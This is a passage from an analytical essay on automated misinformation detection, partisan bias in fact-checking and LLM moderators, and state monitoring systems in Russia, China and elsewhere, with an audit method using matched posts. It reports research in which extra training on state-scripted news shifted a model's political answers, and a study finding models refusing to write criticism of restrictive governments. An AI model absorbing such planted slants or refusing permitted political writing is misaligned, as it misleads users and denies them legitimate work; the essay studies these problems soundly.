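| Republicans | 60.05% | 10.41% | 69.79% |
| Democrats | 39.95% | 6.78% | 30.21% |

Republicans wrote 2.3 times as many of the posts that received a published correction as Democrats did. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans wrote 81.9% of such posts, and narrowest on the economy, at 63.7%. This wasn't because Republicans post more, since Democrats were still the larger group in a random sample of 474,394 posts, although the Republican share had grown considerably since Elon Musk bought Twitter.

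The researchers had to guess each user's party from the accounts the user followed. When their two methods disagreed, they used a language model to read the user's posts and settle the disagreement. Either method alone gave a smaller ratio, 1.7 or 2.1, but in the same direction.

### Objections to the standard of truth

The volunteers who write notes choose which posts to examine, and they tend to challenge posts from the other political side. *Request a Note* (2025) compares the posts that X users asked volunteers to check with the posts that received notes, and finds that the two sets differ markedly in their authors' party affiliations. Professional fact-checkers also choose what to examine, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites earlier research that found partisan differences in what PolitiFact and Snopes select.

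If more of the volunteers were Democrats, more false Republican posts would attract a correction. Renault and his co-authors reply that requiring agreement across the political divide should have reduced any such imbalance, but the share of notes on Republican posts rose from 60% of those proposed to 70% of those published. This is a good answer to the suspicion that one side simply outvoted the other. It doesn't show how many falsehoods each side posted, because the data leave out false posts that nobody chose to examine. To find that out, someone would have to check every post in a random sample from both sides.

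The website ratings have a different weakness. People may distrust an outlet because it publishes nonsense or because they have never heard of it. The lowest-rated sites included Before It's News and Not Allowed To, which few people would defend. But a national panel might also give a low rating to a small local site that was first to publish the mayor's tender documents (b).

Both methods also use agreement between parties as a substitute for truth. This works well for a doctored photograph, which people of any party can compare with the original, but supporters of an accused politician may reject good evidence. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Biden's posts, and only 13 achieved helpful status. The researchers treat nearly all the others as partisan quibbles. They may be right, but the count doesn't show whether some were sound corrections that his supporters would not endorse.

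These objections weaken the estimates but don't refute them. Several imperfect methods, including one that relied on Republicans' own judgement, gave results in the same direction for American social media in this period. An auditor who knows only that a system flags more conservatives does not yet have a reason to call it biased.

Mosleh and his co-authors argue that platforms may accept unequal results because reducing misinformation and bots is a legitimate aim. That aim stays the same whichever party governs, because an election does not change whether a story is fabricated. The same defence would not work for a trust criterion, because the governing party wants to protect the government's standing and the opposition does not.

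### Language models as judges

Users now ask chatbots to settle these disputes. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied 1,671,841 English-language requests to check posts on X between February and September 2025. Users sent the requests to Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, and its competitor Perplexity. Grok's users leaned Republican and Perplexity's leaned Democratic, but both bots rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats' posts. Users from both parties also asked about Republicans' posts more often.

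Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both judged. In 13.6% of cases, one called a claim true and the other called it false. The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, but the humans agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers access directly came closer to the humans' level of agreement than the bot on X did, so a buyer should test the version it will use. A hundred posts are too few to show whether either bot made more mistakes about one party than another.

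A bot's reputation can matter apart from its accuracy. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' verdicts made people's beliefs more accurate. But when participants knew which model had produced a verdict, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's verdicts, though not to Perplexity's.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that language models had acquired measurable political leanings from their training text, and that further training on partisan text could shift those leanings. The leanings carried over into detectors of hate speech and misinformation built on the models. That work preceded today's practice of giving a general-purpose model written instructions, which are a second possible source of bias.

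In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six openly available models impersonate imaginary people, using short descriptions (personas) from a collection of 200,000. Each model answered a 62-question political questionnaire in character. The researchers kept the most extreme personas, 400 for each of two selections, and had the models judge in those roles whether posts and memes were hateful.

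Overall accuracy barely moved. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, it was 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% on average with one. The change appeared when the team used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, flagged these shares of them:

| Group attacked | Playing left-wing personas | Playing right-wing personas |
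|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

With either political persona, the model was more likely to flag attacks on that persona's own side as hateful. Overall accuracy can easily hide this bias. Given 100 posts attacking left-wingers and 100 attacking right-wingers, the left-wing personas would catch 124 in total and the right-wing personas 117. These totals are close, but the right-wing personas would catch far fewer of the attacks on left-wingers than the left-wing personas would.

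Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern more weakly. A smaller Llama model instead flagged more content of every kind in its left-wing roles, including attacks on the right. Civelli and colleagues suspect that larger models are more biased towards their assigned side, but three text models from two families are weak evidence for a trend.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on the same questionnaire, using 300 variations in wording, language, answer format and other details. Most of the larger models leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions. But changing the language of the questions often shifted a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10, and changing other details also shifted it. They conclude that a single run of the questionnaire is an unreliable measure.

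The smallest model scored near the centre because its individual answers leaned left or right no more consistently than random answers would. A supplier's assurance that a model scored as "politically centrist" may therefore mean only that the model couldn't interpret the questions.

Debevc and colleagues gave the models political roles and found modest effects on hate speech detection. The estimated probability that a post was hateful varied across roles and wordings with a standard deviation of at most 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. The group under attack mattered more. The models were best at telling hateful posts from harmless ones when the posts concerned LGBTQ+ people, and worst when they concerned women. In a second task, the models judged whether 30 debate topics were worded for or against their subject. Strong political roles cut accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 percentage points, while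 a centrist role cut it by about 3.

The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both drew on the same collection of hate speech about women, Muslims, Jews and other identity groups, and Civelli and colleagues also found small effects on those posts. Qwen2.5-32B flagged between 28% and 33% of them, depending on its role. The large differences came from posts about political groups, which Debevc and colleagues did not include in their hate-speech test.

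Their method would also have missed much of the pattern. They averaged each model's scores across all the groups under attack, so a rise for one group and a fall for another would have cancelled out. The roles also differed, because Civelli and colleagues deliberately chose extreme ones. They picked these roles using single runs of the questionnaire that Debevc and colleagues consider unreliable, but mistakes in sorting personas would normally blur the difference between left and right and are unlikely to have created it.

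An operator is unlikely to tell a moderation model to adopt a Marxist persona, but might well tell it that it works for the mayor's office. Neither team tested an instruction like the second one. Their results are a good reason to test it on posts about the mayor and posts about the mayor's rivals, and to report the results for each group separately.

A model with a reputation for political bias won't necessarily show that bias when it labels posts. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to label American news broadcasts, then repeated this with models from xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Other researchers had described some of these models as left-leaning, neutral or conservative. All matched human labels about equally well, and their labels showed the same difference between left- and right-leaning stations. However, recognising a partisan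 broadcast may be easier than deciding whether an accusation is harmful, and models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes.

### Governments in the training data

Political influence on a model can also come from sources other than parties. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 24 disputed questions. On all five questions about China's conduct, DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, sided with the Chinese government, while most of the others opposed it. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to favour the country whose language was used in the question. A city whose residents post in two languages would need to test its system in both.

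In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced one way this can happen. They searched a large public collection of training text for long passages that matched news articles scripted or selected by China's Communist Party. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the term. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would remove few of them.

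The team then gave a small open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on scripted news articles. After 6,400 of them, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no and cited the country's "people's democracy".

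The researchers also compared 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its national language. Commercial models queried in that language described the government more favourably in countries where the state controlled the media more tightly. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't prove the cause by itself, but the training experiment makes their explanation plausible. A government could have caused this effect without intending to. If a ministry fills the web with its own account of a train crash and deletes other versions, it also changes what a model learns about the crash.

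Political bias can also appear in what models refuse to write. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* The board tested ten widely used models with seven kinds of request, such as writing a critical pamphlet or limerick or giving reasons to join a protest. The targets were authorities in five countries that restrict criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that largely permit it (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In *An Export We Don't Want*, board member Suzor writes that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise the restrictive governments as the permissive ones.

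The requests were in English and came from a user in Australia, where none of those restrictions apply. According to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Anthropic's Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against President Trump or King Charles but declined to write one against the king of Thailand or China's leader. The board could not determine the cause. The models may have absorbed the restrictions from their training data, or the companies may have weighed their legal risks.

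A model that won't write a pamphlet against a king might still allow someone else's pamphlet when moderating. Waight and colleagues also measured how models answer questions, not which posts they flag. Both studies identify a risk that an auditor of a rumour detector should test directly, especially if the detector will judge claims about a government that controls most of the local press.

Having a government enforce neutrality raises the same problem. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy against AI companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions" (Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). To apply it, officials would have to decide what counts as an undistorted answer, including when the question is about the administration they serve.

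### An audit with matched posts

The most direct test is to change only who a post criticises. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with scenarios in which one country violates international law by attacking another. It swapped the two countries and compared each model's answers. The 5,600 pairs of prompts covered seven open models. A separate model scored each pair of answers for unequal treatment, from 0 to 15.

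Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers estimated how much difference to expect without bias by running the same scenarios with invented countries and with real ones that had no recent conflict. Every model treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than these comparison countries, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. The researchers also reworded a prompt's opening sentence without swapping the countries. Rewording alone produced considerable differences, and swapping the countries added about 1.24 points.

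An auditor can test a rumour detector with pairs of posts that differ only in the party or office they mention. For example, one post might say "The mayor's brother owns part of the winning firm" and its twin "The opposition leader's brother owns part of the winning firm". Both should be about an invented city, because swapping the names of real politicians could make a true claim false, and a good detector would then have a reason to treat the two posts differently. Besides accusations, the test posts should include opinions, satire, questions and reports that link to documents, because a detector may be fair about bribery stories but biased when it assesses jokes.

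Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 pairs and gets these results:

| | Flagged when the target is in opposition | Not flagged when the target is in opposition |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged when the target governs** | 200 | 90 |
| **Not flagged when the target governs** | 30 | 680 |

The system flagged 290 of the 1,000 posts about people in government and 230 of their twins about the opposition, a gap of 6 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 120 pairs in which the system flagged only one of the two posts, since it treated both posts the same way in the other 880.

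If the target's office made no difference, those 120 pairs should split about evenly, 60 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that:

statistic = (90 − 30)² ÷ (90 + 30) = 3,600 ÷ 120 = 30

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of at least 30 less than once in ten million. An erratic model might also treat many twins differently, but those differences would tend to cancel out, so the lopsided split of 90 to 30 is what shows favour to the government. Running some unchanged posts twice would show how erratic the system is.

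The calculation assumes that each pair is a separate test. If the auditor made all 1,000 pairs by putting different names into 20 sentences, one odd sentence could account for much of the gap, and the true uncertainty would be far greater. Abboud and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their margins of error over scenarios instead of single pairs.

A large statistic also doesn't mean a large effect. How much the 6-point gap matters depends on what a flag does and how many posts the system handles. In the earlier example of a million posts a month, 200,000 were legitimate criticism. If the same gap applied to all of them, criticism of the government would get 12,000 more flags a month than equivalent criticism of the opposition.

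Tests with matched posts can't detect every bias, because real supporters of two parties write about different subjects in different words. The auditor should also draw random samples of real posts from each side and check which contain false claims, using evidence the officials concerned did not control. People from both sides should do the checking, without knowing which posts the system flagged. The auditor can then compare the two sides by the share of legitimate criticism the system flagged and the share of falsehoods it missed.

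In this comparison, a flag must count as correct only if the flagged claim is false, even if the system is designed to flag claims that damage trust. If damage to trust were the standard, flags on accurate criticism would count as correct.

The samples need to be large. Suppose the system flags 20% of one side's legitimate criticism and 14% of the other's. That gap could easily be chance with 200 such posts from each side, but almost certainly isn't with 1,000 from each. A platform that reports "no significant difference" between parties should say how many posts it examined.

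One audit may not show why a system flags critics of the government more often. Suppose party A governs when the auditor finds the 6-point gap. The system may favour party A, perhaps because of its annotators' leanings, or it may favour whoever is in office. Repeating the audit after party B takes power distinguishes between the two explanations.

| What the system favours | Who gets more flags while A governs | Who gets more flags once B governs |
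|---|---|---|
| Party A | Critics of A | Critics of A |
| Whoever governs | Critics of A | Critics of B |

New labels from politically mixed annotators might correct a preference for one party, but they wouldn't correct a preference for whoever governs if it comes from the labelling rule itself.

The supplier may have updated the system between the two audits, so the auditor should keep the old version and run both versions on the same posts. If the system uses a language model that was trained before the election, it may still treat A as the government. Stating in the test posts who holds office would show whether this affects the results.

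An auditor can begin testing before an election by using posts about an invented city. Each party governs in half the posts, so the auditor can compare how the software treats both parties in and out of office. This doesn't test how the staff who review the software's flags behave once they work for a different mayor. Where one party has governed for decades, the closest substitute for a change of government may be a city that uses the same system under a different party.

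## How governments and platforms have used such systems

Auditors need access to a detection system to run matched posts through it, and governments seldom grant access to systems used to monitor their critics. Most of what outsiders know about Russia's systems comes from files stolen by the Cyberpartisans, a group of Belarusian hackers. In November 2022 the group announced that it had copied more than two terabytes of files from the General Radio Frequency Centre, a state enterprise under Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor. The centre's official job is to manage radio frequencies, but its staff also search the internet for material that the authorities want to remove or know about.

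*Inside the Censorship Machine*, by the Russian investigative outlet IStories, draws on over two million documents, images and emails from the archive. IStories worked on the files with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and others. The centre confirmed the attack but said the hackers had not reached classified information.

The hackers openly wanted to damage the regulator, but they gave journalists the whole archive, so the newsrooms did not have to rely on the hackers' selection. The newsrooms did not always agree about what they found. Meduza's *A ‘Wild Boar’ trained by Yandex* and IStories both report that the search company Yandex raised the number of automated searches the centre could make each day, while The Bell's *A regulator leak helps us understand how censorship works* reports that Yandex refused.

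### Keywords, cards and weekly reports

The monitoring known to be running in 2022 was fairly crude. Programs searched news sites and some social networks for keywords and made a "card" for each suspected violation, and an operator accepted or rejected each card. Staff searched Instagram, Telegram and several other networks by hand. One new analyst said she drew up at least 100 cards a day.

Much of this work concerned the president's reputation. According to IStories' *How Roskomnadzor Protects Putin's Power*, the search terms included "bald dwarf", "chief corrupt official" and "palace". In 2021 the opposition politician Alexei Navalny had published an investigation into a Black Sea palace that he said belonged to Putin. A search for "palace" would find that investigation as well as invented stories and jokes about palaces.

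Staff compiled reports on negative posts about Putin daily in 2021 and weekly by late 2022. At the peak, in autumn 2022, they found more than 1,000 critical messages a week. They recorded in one report that internet users had called Putin's brief stop in Kaliningrad a "cheap performance". Staff also tracked criticism of lesser officials. They wrote a 42-page memo on criticism of Alexander Khinshtein, a parliamentary committee chairman, and added that he had repeatedly made statements of doubtful logic.

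Some reports covered ordinary grievances that a responsive government would want to know about. Residents of Chelyabinsk blamed their city's authorities for smog, and people in Shadrinsk rallied against hospital cuts. But the centre's reports on regional discontent also listed upcoming protests and the "measures taken" to quell them. The centre shared its findings through a private messaging app that had about 1,000 registered users, mostly law enforcement officers.

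Roskomnadzor also had 150,000 social media posts removed in the first ten months of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to an internal report cited by Meduza. Its staff had found 169,000 "fakes" about the war and 40,000 calls to protest. In practice, a "fake" was a post that contradicted the official account, regardless of the evidence for the post. Officials also wanted Yandex's results to exclude search phrases such as "Russian military atrocities in Bucha", a town where United Nations investigators documented dozens of unlawful killings.

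The centre also tracked publications linking a senator, Artem Sheikin, to corruption and a plagiarised dissertation, and the authorities had them removed or blocked the pages. Anyone can check the plagiarism claim by comparing the dissertation with the texts it allegedly copies, much as anyone can read the tender documents in post (b).

### What Vepr was meant to do

Vepr ("wild boar") was the centre's plan to automate and extend this work. The system was meant to find "points of information tension". IStories describes these as publications that could provoke a public reaction. Meduza quotes a narrower definition, under which someone spreads socially significant information "in the guise of true facts" and endangers public safety. Unlike the first definition, this one suggests that the information is false.

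The list of targets does not include that requirement. It has separate items for "fakes" about leading state figures and for a negative attitude towards them. If the mayor in the bridge example counted as a leading state figure, the invented bribe in post (a) would fall under the first item, and all four posts would fall under the second.

IStories also published a list of 101 topics. Some, such as child pornography and the promotion of suicide, are things most governments try to restrict. Others are criticism of the president, healthcare, schools, the police and the standard of living. Staff were already compiling reports on many of these topics, so the list is evidence of existing monitoring as well as plans.

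The planners justified this by pointing to the 1980s, when, in their view, "sleeping" grievances in the Soviet Union grew quickly once people promoted them. This is close to Chief Justice Holt's argument of 1704, but the planners also wanted Vepr to predict which topics would turn into protests. The system was supposed to build psychological portraits of the people spreading those topics as well. The Federal Security Service (FSB) and another agency would have to approve its model of threats and "violators".

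According to The Bell, the planners also hoped that Vepr would publish denials automatically. Such a system could deny the story about the mayor's brother (c) before anyone at city hall had checked who owned the firm. In the Chinese experiments on failed denials, people who saw one official denial proved false were less likely to believe the next.

### How well the Russian software worked

An internal presentation gives the share of automatic finds that a human confirmed in January 2022, which is the system's precision.

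| Subject | Neural network | Keyword lists |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 72% | 78% |
| Suicide | 60% | 50% |
| Child pornography | 79% | 34% |
| Islamic State | 14% | 27% |
| Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist group | 20% | 30% |

The keyword figures come from social networks, while the neural network seems to have worked on Yandex search results, so the columns are not fairly comparable. Even so, staff rejected about six in seven of the items the network flagged on Islamic State. IStories found no sign in the files that the networks could yet recognise "fakes" about the president or calls to overthrow the government, although staff were labelling examples to train them.

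An expert who attended the centre's conferences told IStories that predicting unrest from posts would be less reliable than flipping a coin, and that hiring several hundred poorly paid moderators would be cheaper. He was speaking about the technology of 2022 or early 2023. Language models have since made it much easier to sort posts by topic and tone, which is a good part of Vepr's task. Forecasting a protest is a different problem because it depends on events nobody has posted about yet.

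Oculus, a companion system for pictures and video, has a clearer start date. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's media watchdog launches search system of banned content Oculus* (2023) quotes an official account saying that the system was working at full scale after tests in December 2022. The developers planned for it to process over 200,000 images a day, compared with about 100 images and 100 videos when the work was done by hand.

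The official description of Oculus mentions extremism, illegal rallies, suicide, drugs and "LGBT propaganda". The leaked specification also covers caricatures of the president and comparisons of him to Hitler or a traitor. A classification for training the system included labels for Putin as a crab, a moth and a vampire. In a demonstration in February 2022, the developers said that Oculus had recognised wrist cuts, banned symbols and a masked person, but they presented no results on protests. The launch is therefore only weak evidence that Oculus could recognise political satire, although it is good evidence that the system ran.

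### Is Vepr running?

Vepr's planned launch date is uncertain. Meduza gives July 2023, and IStories gives the end of 2024. According to IPI's *Roskomnadzor automates tracking of “extremism” and “fake news” with new surveillance systems*, the newspaper Vedomosti reported in February 2023 that Roskomnadzor was testing Vepr and planned to start using it later that year.

Two later accounts treat it as operational. Darbinyan (2025), in *How Russia's New Internet Restrictions Work and How to Get Around Them*, describes Vepr and Oculus as automated systems that search public posts by keyword and do not identify anonymous users. Such a tool would be much simpler than the planned one. His article is an opinion piece with practical advice, and he cites no source for this description.

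The other account comes from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, which represents a party to the war. Its *The kremlin Is Intensifying Digital Repression* (2026) credits Oculus and Vepr with blocking 1.289 million resources in 2025 and puts their effectiveness at about 60%, but doesn't explain what the 60% measures or offer evidence for it. The service appears to have credited the two systems with every page Roskomnadzor blocked that year. The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Record 1.3M Web Pages in 2025* (2026) gives 1.289 million as Roskomnadzor's total, including 229,300 pages about drugs and 155,600 with child pornography. Nobody has shown how many of those blocks began with either system. A second Ukrainian state body, cited in Ukrinform's *Russia planning to introduce AI-powered internet traffic censorship*, used almost the same total without mentioning Vepr.

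Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor had built a newer system, a machine-learning filter for internet traffic, at a cost of 2.27 billion roubles. It supplements Russia's existing filtering equipment. Roskomnadzor has disclosed little about the filter except that it uses a Russian-made model running on in-house infrastructure. The filter can block access to a site, whereas Vepr was meant to find and assess what people write, so the report does not show whether a working version of Vepr exists.

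### Six million critical profiles

In October 2026 a deputy head of Russia's Federal Agency for Youth Affairs told a parliamentary meeting that the agency monitored 12.5 million social media accounts and profiles every day. The Insider's *Russian authorities track 6 million social media profiles critical of the war* (2026) reports that, by the agency's count, 6 million of them criticised the war or the army. The deputy head linked another 1.1 million to political violence and criticism of the authorities. The meeting was about protecting children online, but he did not say how many of the accounts belonged to minors.

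He also didn't explain how the agency recognises criticism, whether its categories overlap or how many people run the profiles. If a program assigned the categories, its error rate is unknown. The 6 million figure is a claim about the scale of the monitoring and a poor estimate of opposition to the war.

Court records are firmer evidence. Journalists from the magazine DOXA found 48 rulings from 2025 and the first half of 2026 in which the prosecution was based on information from the agency's monitoring centre. In one case, the centre reported Sergei Sokolov, from Magnitogorsk, to prosecutors for comments criticising the army, and he was fined 30,000 roubles ($373). The agency's head claimed a much larger effect, about 500 criminal cases in 2024 alone. He had a reason to promote his agency's work, but the journalists could count only the rulings they found, so the true number may well be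 higher than 48.

### Criticism and crowds in China

The Russian centre collected criticism of Putin whether or not anyone was planning a protest. Research on China suggested that censors there distinguished between criticism of the government and collective expression. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, built a system to download millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could reach them, so they could later see which posts had disappeared.

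King and colleagues found that posts harshly criticising the state, its leaders or its policies were no more likely to be deleted than other posts. Censors concentrated on subjects that might lead people to act together. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of the artist Ai Weiwei's arrest in April 2011, which set off a burst of posts and a sharp rise in deletions. Other bursts of discussion did not raise the rate of deletion. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, censors also removed many posts about a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation. The rumour did not criticise the government, but it sent crowds to the shops.

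In the existing posts, those that criticised the government might have differed in some other way from the ones that vanished. For a second study, the same team therefore wrote its own posts, varied them at random and submitted them to Chinese sites. Posts about collective action disappeared more often, but criticism of the government alone did not make a post more likely to disappear.

On this account, the post about the rigged tender (b) might stay up while a call to meet outside city hall on Saturday came down. King and his colleagues suggested that leaders benefit from leaving such complaints up because they learn which local officials are unpopular. The study measured only deletion, however, and authorities may still keep a record of posts they leave up.

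Later researchers disputed how much criticism the censors tolerated. In 2019 the political scientists Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued that much of the surviving criticism concerned policies on which the government had asked for public comment. If so, its survival is weak evidence that the censors tolerated uninvited criticism. The Weibo data from the censorship-detection competition do not resolve the dispute. The platform had removed nearly all the posts about the kindergarten, but it could have done so either to suppress criticism or to keep angry parents from gathering.

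The 2013 findings also concern a system that relied heavily on human readers and keywords. A censor with limited staff has a practical reason to concentrate on crowds, but automation weakens it.

### Instructions for a language model

A dataset reported in 2025 suggests how automation might extend censorship in China. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes 300 gigabytes of data containing 133,000 pieces of content and instructions for a language model to classify and rank sensitive material. The 38 categories range from sport and culture to contested political subjects. In one item, described by TechCrunch in March 2025, a business owner complained that corrupt local police were extorting entrepreneurs.

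A keyword filter might miss that complaint if the writer avoided the obvious words, but a language model can detect it from the events described, even if the writer uses a nickname for the police or tells the story as a joke. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, said that training a model on such instructions would make state control of information significantly more efficient and fine-grained.

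Nobody has established who made the dataset. It seems to be meant for "public opinion" work, which in China includes monitoring, answering, steering and deleting discussion. If the business owner's complaint ranked high, it might go to an anti-corruption office, a censor or the police it accuses. The data contain instructions for ranking posts but no record of what anyone did with the rankings, so they cannot show that a government or platform ever used them.

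For *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied procurement documents, company filings and more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers. They conclude that AI now does much of the online censorship in China and can flag and delete banned material within seconds. Large firms such as Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship tools to smaller companies, which are legally required to police their own users.

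People still make many of the political judgements. Employers ask for "political acumen" and a sense of which news is sensitive, and most often offer between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Reviewers also report when the software deletes a post the party would have allowed, or leaves up one the party would want removed, so that engineers can bring the software closer to the party's preferences.

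Platforms can also leave a post up but push it down search results, move it down a comment thread or show it to fewer people. The writer may never find out, and the 2013 method of checking whether a post still existed would have counted such a post as tolerated. According to Ryan and colleagues, users generally do not know how companies reach these decisions and have no formal way to appeal.

Job advertisements are a good guide to what work companies want done, but they can't show how many posts software removes without human review, or how many of those posts are true. Company brochures are even weaker evidence. Eefung, a Changsha firm that sells monitoring tools to government and corporate clients, says one of them makes analysts more than ten times as efficient. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the Australian report, although most of the report's material on censorship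 comes from Chinese companies' own statements.

### Britain, the United States and India

Governments in democracies also track what people write about them, though they usually have less power over the posts. Britain set up its Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019 and later renamed it the National Security Online Information Team. Its staff look for false narratives on subjects such as public health and elections. If they think a post breaks a platform's own rules, they can refer it to the platform.

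The government defended the unit in a public fact sheet in 2023. Ministers said that it tracked narratives, not individuals, that it did not refer posts by journalists or politicians, and that platforms made their own decisions. Earlier that year, the campaign group Big Brother Watch had published records, obtained by people who requested their own data, showing that government units had logged politicians', academics' and journalists' criticism of pandemic policy.

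Both accounts can be accurate, because an official can log a post without referring it. The fact sheet is a better defence against the charge of censorship than against the charge of keeping notes on critics. A government referral is also not quite like an ordinary user's complaint, because the same government regulates the platform.

Emails that a committee of the US House of Representatives released in 2025 show how the subject matter can widen. During the riots that followed the Southport attack in 2024, the British unit wrote to TikTok about anti-immigrant content and claims that the police treated some groups more leniently than others. The government had good reason to worry about incitement that week, but complaints of unequal policing are a political opinion, much like (d), and many people who held it took no part in the violence.

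In February 2025, The Intercept reported on a procurement document from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants. ICE wanted a contractor to search social media for threats to its staff and offices, and also to rate posts about the agency as positive, neutral or negative. Searching for threats would serve the legitimate aim of protecting staff. Rating tone would also pick out people who only dislike the agency, including those who object peacefully to an arrest on their street. The document is evidence of what ICE wanted to buy, but not of what a contractor delivered or whether a negative rating alone ever led to an investigation.

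The Indian state of Maharashtra was more open about its aim. In March 2025 its government approved a media monitoring centre with a budget of about 100 million rupees. Staff would sort coverage of the government into positive and negative, and issue a prompt clarification when a report was misleading or negative. The criterion is almost as broad as the Russian one, since a true report of a rigged tender would count as negative. The planned response is a public reply, which readers can compare with the original report. A plan cannot show whether the centre would do anything else with its files on critical journalists.

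### One wrong decision, many times over

Software can suppress criticism of officials even when nobody has set it up to protect them. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption about batons and kicks. Sixteen months later Meta, Facebook's owner, removed it automatically.

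A human reviewer had earlier decided that the same cartoon broke Meta's rule on dangerous individuals and organisations. Meta then added it to a bank of forbidden images, and its software removed matching copies. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal, this time under its rule on violence and incitement. It restored the post only after the Oversight Board took up the case.

The board reported in 2022 that 215 people had appealed against removals caused by this entry in the bank, and that 98% of them had won. Each successful appeal restored only one post. Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the board intervened, so the software could still remove other posts containing it.

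In most systems, a high success rate on appeal overstates the overall error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But here the software was matching copies of one cartoon, so the removals were presumably also wrong for people who never appealed, unless they had added words that broke a rule.

The matching software worked as intended and would have scored excellently on a test of finding copies, but the image it was matching had been mislabelled. The board recommended that Meta reassess any banked image that attracted many successful appeals and publish the error rates for its banks.

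### Answering rumours without removing them

During the Ebola epidemic in Liberia in 2014 and 2015, Internews, an organisation that supports local media, ran a rumour tracker called DeySay, with UNICEF among its partners. False rumours could lead to deaths, because a family that believed a treatment centre was poisoning its patients might hide a sick relative at home and catch the disease.

Health workers and volunteers sent in the rumours they heard by free text message. A central team looked for patterns and passed accurate information to local journalists and aid workers, who could answer a rumour where it was spreading. The team removed nothing and did not need to know who had started a rumour. Its work resembled that of the wartime rumour clinics, but with less interest in the government's reputation.

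Many rumours about Ebola involved distrust of the government, some of which was reasonable after a long civil war. DeySay could treat that distrust as information about what people needed to hear. It is hard to estimate how many infections DeySay's replies prevented, because burial teams, radio campaigns and new treatment centres were operating in the same months.

A tracker like this is weak against organised deception, because people who are paid to spread a story won't stop when a journalist answers it. It also relies on trusted local sources to deliver the reply. Where the government has forced them out, as Roskomnadzor did by blocking independent media, officials have to reply themselves, and people may not believe them.

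### Criterion, consequence and openness

| System | What it looks for | What a flag leads to | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roskomnadzor's centre, 2022 | "Fakes", calls to protest, criticism of officials | Reports to security agencies, removal, blocking | Leaked files |
| Vepr, as planned | False news and negative opinion about officials | Forecasts, automatic denials, data for security agencies | Leaked plans |
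| Chinese platforms | Content the party considers sensitive | Deletion or reduced reach | Job advertisements, company documents, tests of which posts vanish |
| Britain's unit | False narratives | A record, sometimes a referral to a platform | Fact sheet, data requests, released emails |
| ICE, as planned | Threats and negative posts | A report to the agency | Procurement document |
| Maharashtra's centre, as planned | Misleading or negative coverage | A public reply | Government resolution |
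| Meta's image bank | Copies of images judged to break a rule | Automatic removal | Oversight Board decision |
| DeySay | Health rumours | Accurate information for local media | The project's own publications |

Roskomnadzor's centre, ICE and Maharashtra all chose criteria that cover true criticism. What happens to the critic depends mainly on who receives the flagged story. A press officer in Mumbai might answer a story about a rigged tender with a statement, while a Russian monitoring centre might send a similar story to a prosecutor.

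That difference may not last, because a government can change who receives the results without changing the software. Once staff have sorted coverage into positive and negative, a new minister could ask for the names of the people behind the negative coverage. A list of false reports about closed polling stations would be far less useful to that minister. A narrow criterion for what to flag therefore protects people even after the officials who promised a mild response have left.

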